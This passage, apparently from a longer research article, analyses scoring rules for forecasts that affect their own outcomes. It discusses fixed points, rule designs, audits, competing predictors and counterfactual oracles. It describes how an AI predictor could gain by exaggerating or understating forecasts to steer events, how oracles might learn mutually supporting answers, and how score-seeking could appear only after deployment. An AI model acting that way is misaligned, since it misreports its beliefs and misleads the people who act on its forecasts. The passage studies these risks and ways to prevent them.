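Only the announcement of 66.7% is still accurate after people respond to it, but announcing 95% scores much better. The best announcement under the log score is about 95.8%, which makes the event 87.1% likely. Under the Brier score, the best announcement is 100%, although the event then happens only 90% of the time.

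The expected log score is minus the sum of the outcome's entropy and the regret. Normally a predictor can change only the regret, but here its forecast also changes the entropy. Announcing 95% instead of 66.7% raises the event's chance from 66.7% to 86.5%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The entropy falls from 0.637 to 0.396, while the regret rises by 0.053.

For small exaggerations, the regret grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the entropy falls in direct proportion to it. A small exaggeration therefore raises the expected score in this example, by almost 0.005 for the first percentage point above 66.7%. This would not hold for an event whose accurate forecast was exactly 50%, because a small change in probability there has almost no effect on entropy.

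The predictor sometimes gains by understating the favourite's chances. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also considers elections in which a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if the forecast is 50%, and confident forecasts pull that chance towards 50% according to Chan's formula. A forecast of about 73% would be accurate, but a forecast of about 68% gets the highest expected log score and leaves the candidate with a 76% chance. The lower forecast scores better because it keeps the race from becoming closer and therefore harder to predict.

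### Fixed points

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a fixed point if it matches the predictor's beliefs about the outcome after making that report. In the example, 66.7% is the only fixed point. If the resulting probability changes continuously with the report, there is at least one fixed point. If the probability also always changes by less than the report does, there is exactly one.

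A forecast that influences its own outcome can have several fixed points, which are probabilities that would be accurate if announced. In one example, a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected log scores of −0.325, −0.673 and −0.325. Even if we could restrict the newspaper's system to accurate forecasts, the log score would give it no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% chance.

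Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other report has a higher expected score. If the public's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

### How inaccurate the best report can be

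Let P(r) be the probability that results from announcing r, and let G(r) be the expected score of an honest predictor, the convex function described earlier. The expected score of announcing r is

G(r) + G′(r) × [P(r) − r].

Setting its slope to zero gives the error of the best report, provided that report is not 0 or 1:

r − P(r) = P′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

The error is the public's sensitivity to the forecast, P′(r), multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the scoring rule. For the log score, that quantity is r(1 − r) × ln[r/(1 − r)], which is never more than 0.224. For the Brier score it is r − ½, which can reach 0.5. If each percentage point in the forecast moves the event's probability by at most a tenth of a point, the best report is off by at most 2.2 points under the log score and 5 points under the Brier score. (Oesterheld and colleagues give larger constants, 0.316 and 0.707,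 because they measure the distance across the probabilities of both outcomes.)

In their simulations of yes-or-no questions, the worst errors reached these limits when the sensitivity was 0.5 or less. The errors shrink at higher sensitivities because the event's probability then follows the forecast more closely. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These worlds were simple, with probabilities that changed in proportion to the forecast, so the results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be for a real bank or election.

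### Designing a rule for influential forecasts

We can make the error as small as we like by setting G′(r) = e^(Kr) with a large enough K, because G′/G″ is then 1/K. In the worked example, K = 70 limits the error to one percentage point. The predictor does best by announcing 70%, which makes the event 69% likely.

This remedy makes the incentive for accuracy very uneven. With K = 70, the regret for a given small error is more than 100,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A person paid by this rule would gain almost nothing from forecasting carefully when the chances are even, and a model trained with it would learn almost nothing about such cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee of accuracy has this kind of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

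The exponential rule also favours high probabilities. In the bank example, an announcement near 90% would earn the highest reward. An organiser could reverse the rule to favour 10%, but would have to know in advance which outcome is the bad one.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With three, the possible reports fill a triangle, and G has contour lines on it, like height on a map. The score depends on how far the resulting probabilities differ from the report in the uphill direction. Errors along a contour therefore barely lower the score, and Oesterheld and colleagues construct a public response that rewards them. The error they prove unavoidable is small, about 0.013 times the sensitivity when the sensitivity is low. The result therefore limits what a scoring rule can guarantee, but it doesn't imply large errors in practice.

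### Accuracy without a reward for influence

Another approach is to change what the predictor maximises. A report is performatively stable if, given the outcome probabilities it produces, no other report would have scored better. Under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

A predictor can reach a stable report by repeatedly announcing the frequency it observed after its last announcement. In the worked example, announcing 50% leads to a frequency of 55%, announcing 55% leads to 58.5%, and the sequence approaches 66.7%. In the bank example, the sequence approaches 10% if it starts below 60% and 90% if it starts above 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this approach safer because the predictor isn't steering towards either result, but it can still help cause a bank run. They also show that prices in a prediction market are close to fixed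 points if each trader has little effect on the price.

Boeken and colleagues instead keep a single score but subtract the part that rewards low entropy. This requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If n cases receive a forecast of f and a share s of them turn out to be yes, the penalty is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for chance, so on average the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the probability it produced. In the worked example, the penalty averages zero for announcing 66.7% and 0.0072 for announcing 95%. The method could suit a hospital that gives the same forecast to many similar patients, but not someone forecasting a particular bank's collapse, which can happen only once.

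### Forecasts for each possible action

Some forecasts have no fixed point, meaning that whatever probability is announced, the response to it makes the forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and prevents the surge. If it is 50% or below, the government does nothing and the surge occurs.

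The forecaster can avoid this by making a separate forecast for each action, such as few cases with distancing and many without. These forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides, as long as they affect the outcome only through that decision. That condition can fail if the actions are defined too broadly. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a professor asks for a forecast of how much he will enjoy each nearby restaurant, but the forecast also affects which dish he orders.

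Conditional forecasts create another problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored. Suppose a company wants a product launch to succeed. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company chooses A and her expected log score is −0.693. If she reports a 20% chance for A and is honest about B, the company chooses B, only her honest forecast is scored, and her expected score rises to −0.562. The example comes from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee accurate conditional forecasts when the forecasts may affect the choice of action in any way.

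The company could instead reward the forecaster for success. If she receives 1 point when the launch succeeds, she has reason to steer the company to plan A, but no reason to state its exact chance of success. Boeken and colleagues add a proper score small enough that it can never outweigh the difference between the two plans. If the added score is 0.2 × (1 − squared error), for example, she averages 0.65 points by being honest and 0.41 by lying about plan A. This works only if the company can put a number on every result it cares about and knows roughly how much its options differ in value.

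Another solution is to choose the plan at random. Suppose the company follows the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the plan it chose. Her expected total is the sum of her expected scores on both plans, whichever looks better, so she has no reason to lie about either. But the company must sometimes carry out the plan it believes is worse, and the score on that plan is multiplied by ten. Few people would accept even a small chance of a disastrous action to check a forecast about it.

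### Competing predictors

Hudson removes the reward for steering by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average of the others', as in the Metaculus Peer score. Steering toward an action whose outcome is easier to predict raises everyone's own score equally, so no predictor gains from it.

In the launch example, suppose two predictors both forecast a 20% chance of success for plan A, so the company chooses B. Both score zero if they are honest about B. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 50% for A, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, it chooses A. The honest predictor's expected score is then 0.223 higher than the other's, so each predictor has an incentive to abandon the shared false forecast. Overstating plan B's chances doesn't help either, because the company then chooses B and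 the exaggerated forecast has a lower expected score than an honest one.

Hudson proves that if every predictor knows the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the company chooses the best action and all the predictors report honestly on it. They gain nothing by lying about the other actions or by reporting on them accurately. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of competition has these properties.

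Competition doesn't solve the original problem with unconditional forecasts. In the worked example, suppose two predictors compete but the public responds to only one of them. If both forecast 66.7%, they tie. If the influential predictor forecasts 95% while its rival stays at 66.7%, the event becomes 86.5% likely. The influential predictor's expected score is then 0.050 higher than its rival's, because it has moved the event's probability away from the rival's forecast. Hudson's result therefore depends on forecasting each action separately.

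Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions with eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision maker chose among the actions, and the training software computed how each forecast would change that choice. With the ordinary log score, the networks became accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition between two different forecasts from the same network also removed manipulation produced by an earlier stage of training, and did so faster than training without the reward for influence. Unlike any real predictor, the networks had perfect access to the effect of their forecasts on the decision.

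### Audits

Chan considers penalising a forecaster when an audit finds that she misreported. An audit is more likely to catch a large error than a small one, so the expected penalty grows with the square of the error. For a very small error, the expected penalty is less than what she gains by influencing the outcome. Adding audits to a proper rule therefore makes honesty exactly optimal only for an event with a 50% chance.

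A penalty for error can bring the best announcement close to the honest one. In the Brier score example, an expected penalty of five times the squared error lowers the best announcement from 100% to 69.2%. Keeping it within one point of the honest 66.7% takes a penalty of about 12 times the squared error. Chan prefers to drop the scoring rule and pay the forecaster a fixed salary, less any penalties. The forecaster then has no reason to influence anything, and honesty is best.

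This moves the difficulty to the auditor, who needs independent evidence of the true probability. A subpoena might reveal that a bank's internal estimate differed from its published one, but there may be no separate record of what a language model believed. Chan also doubts that an audit cost can be imposed on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward during training, but would still need to know how large the error was.

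### Answers that nobody sees

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. One, the counterfactual oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that the software occasionally picks a question at random and hides the oracle's answer from everyone. If the oracle's score depends only on those questions, its answers can't affect the outcomes that determine its reward.

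Such an answer predicts what would happen if nobody received it. Suppose the event in the worked example has a 40% chance if there is no announcement. The best hidden answer is 40%, but if people see that answer, the chance becomes 48%. This difference is harmless or even desirable in a warning. A forecast of how many people will die in a flood if nobody is warned is useful because people can act to prevent those deaths. But if a company is planning around the actual outcome, a hidden answer may be badly off.

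If the software hides one answer in a hundred, the other 99 provide no training signal, and people also have to decide without help when an answer is hidden. The version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids both problems by hiding answers only in the system's own planning model, so the result depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post, warns that interactions between several oracles can weaken the protection that hiding answers provides. If two systems forecast the same bank run and one answer is hidden, people can still see the other. Each system is then scored on outcomes that the other has influenced, and they could learn to give answers that support each other.

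Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information an answer can contain. This leaves less room for persuasive wording, but a single number, such as the probability that a bank will fail, can still start a bank run.

### When training rewards influence

Training on past events, as in the forecasting experiments described earlier, does not reward a model for influencing outcomes. The outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts, so P(r) is constant and the usual proof applies.

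If a developer publishes a model's forecasts and then trains it on what happens, the result depends on the algorithm. Suppose the software takes the observed outcome as given and computes how a small change in the forecast would have changed the score. For the log score, the average gradient is

[P(r) − r] / [r(1 − r)],

which is zero at a fixed point. The full effect of changing the forecast includes another term, P′(r) × ln[r/(1 − r)], for the change in the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the first kind of update leaves this term out and so leads towards accurate forecasts, under suitable conditions.

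Developers use reinforcement learning to train models that write forecasts. If a developer publishes the forecasts that a model samples during this training, the reward for each one reflects any effect it had on the outcome. Choosing between finished models by their scores can also favor a model for its forecasts' effect on outcomes. In the worked example, a company that kept whichever model scored best on live questions would prefer one that announced 95% to one that announced 66.7%.

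This happens faster when the influence is stronger. In the worked example, the advantage of 95% over 66.7% reaches twice its standard error after about 130 published forecasts of each kind. If each point in the forecast moves the event's probability by only a hundredth of a point, and the fixed point is 80%, a predictor can gain at most about 0.000016 per question. Detecting that gain by the same standard would take around ten billion forecasts of each kind. A model is therefore unlikely to learn to exploit weak influence by trial and error, though many forecasts that affect the same market or election could have a larger combined effect.

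A model that understands how people respond to forecasts might not need trial and error to find the forecast with the highest expected score. Hudson suggests that a model could learn to search for that forecast, and that training on historical data would not reveal whether it had done so. A model that reports its beliefs and one that seeks the highest score would give the same answers about past events. They would differ only after deployment, when the second could recognise that its forecasts affect events. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an oracle that ignores the consequences of its predictions as ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and says nobody knows how to make it more likely.

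The opposing argument is that training on historical data gives a model no practice at influencing outcomes and no reward for trying. Oesterheld and colleagues describe how such a model might match its forecast to its beliefs without considering the forecast's effects. If its beliefs took account of people's reactions, it would settle on a fixed point. Neither argument establishes how a large language model would generalise, because both depend on what the model has learned to do internally.

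No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether language models trained with proper scores learn to influence outcomes. In related work, Boeken and colleagues tested their penalty on synthetic data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model can learn when people react to its predictions, using data on assignments to job training as an illustration. In the worst case, the people in the model's data fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so good results on that data can be misleading.

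An ordinary calibration check on a record of published forecasts would detect some kinds of manipulation. For example, it would catch the highest-scoring predictor in the worked example, which gives a probability of 95.8% to events that happen 87.1% of the time. But it would miss a predictor that chose between fixed points. If that predictor announced a 90% chance of a run on each of many similar banks, and 90% of them then suffered one, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.
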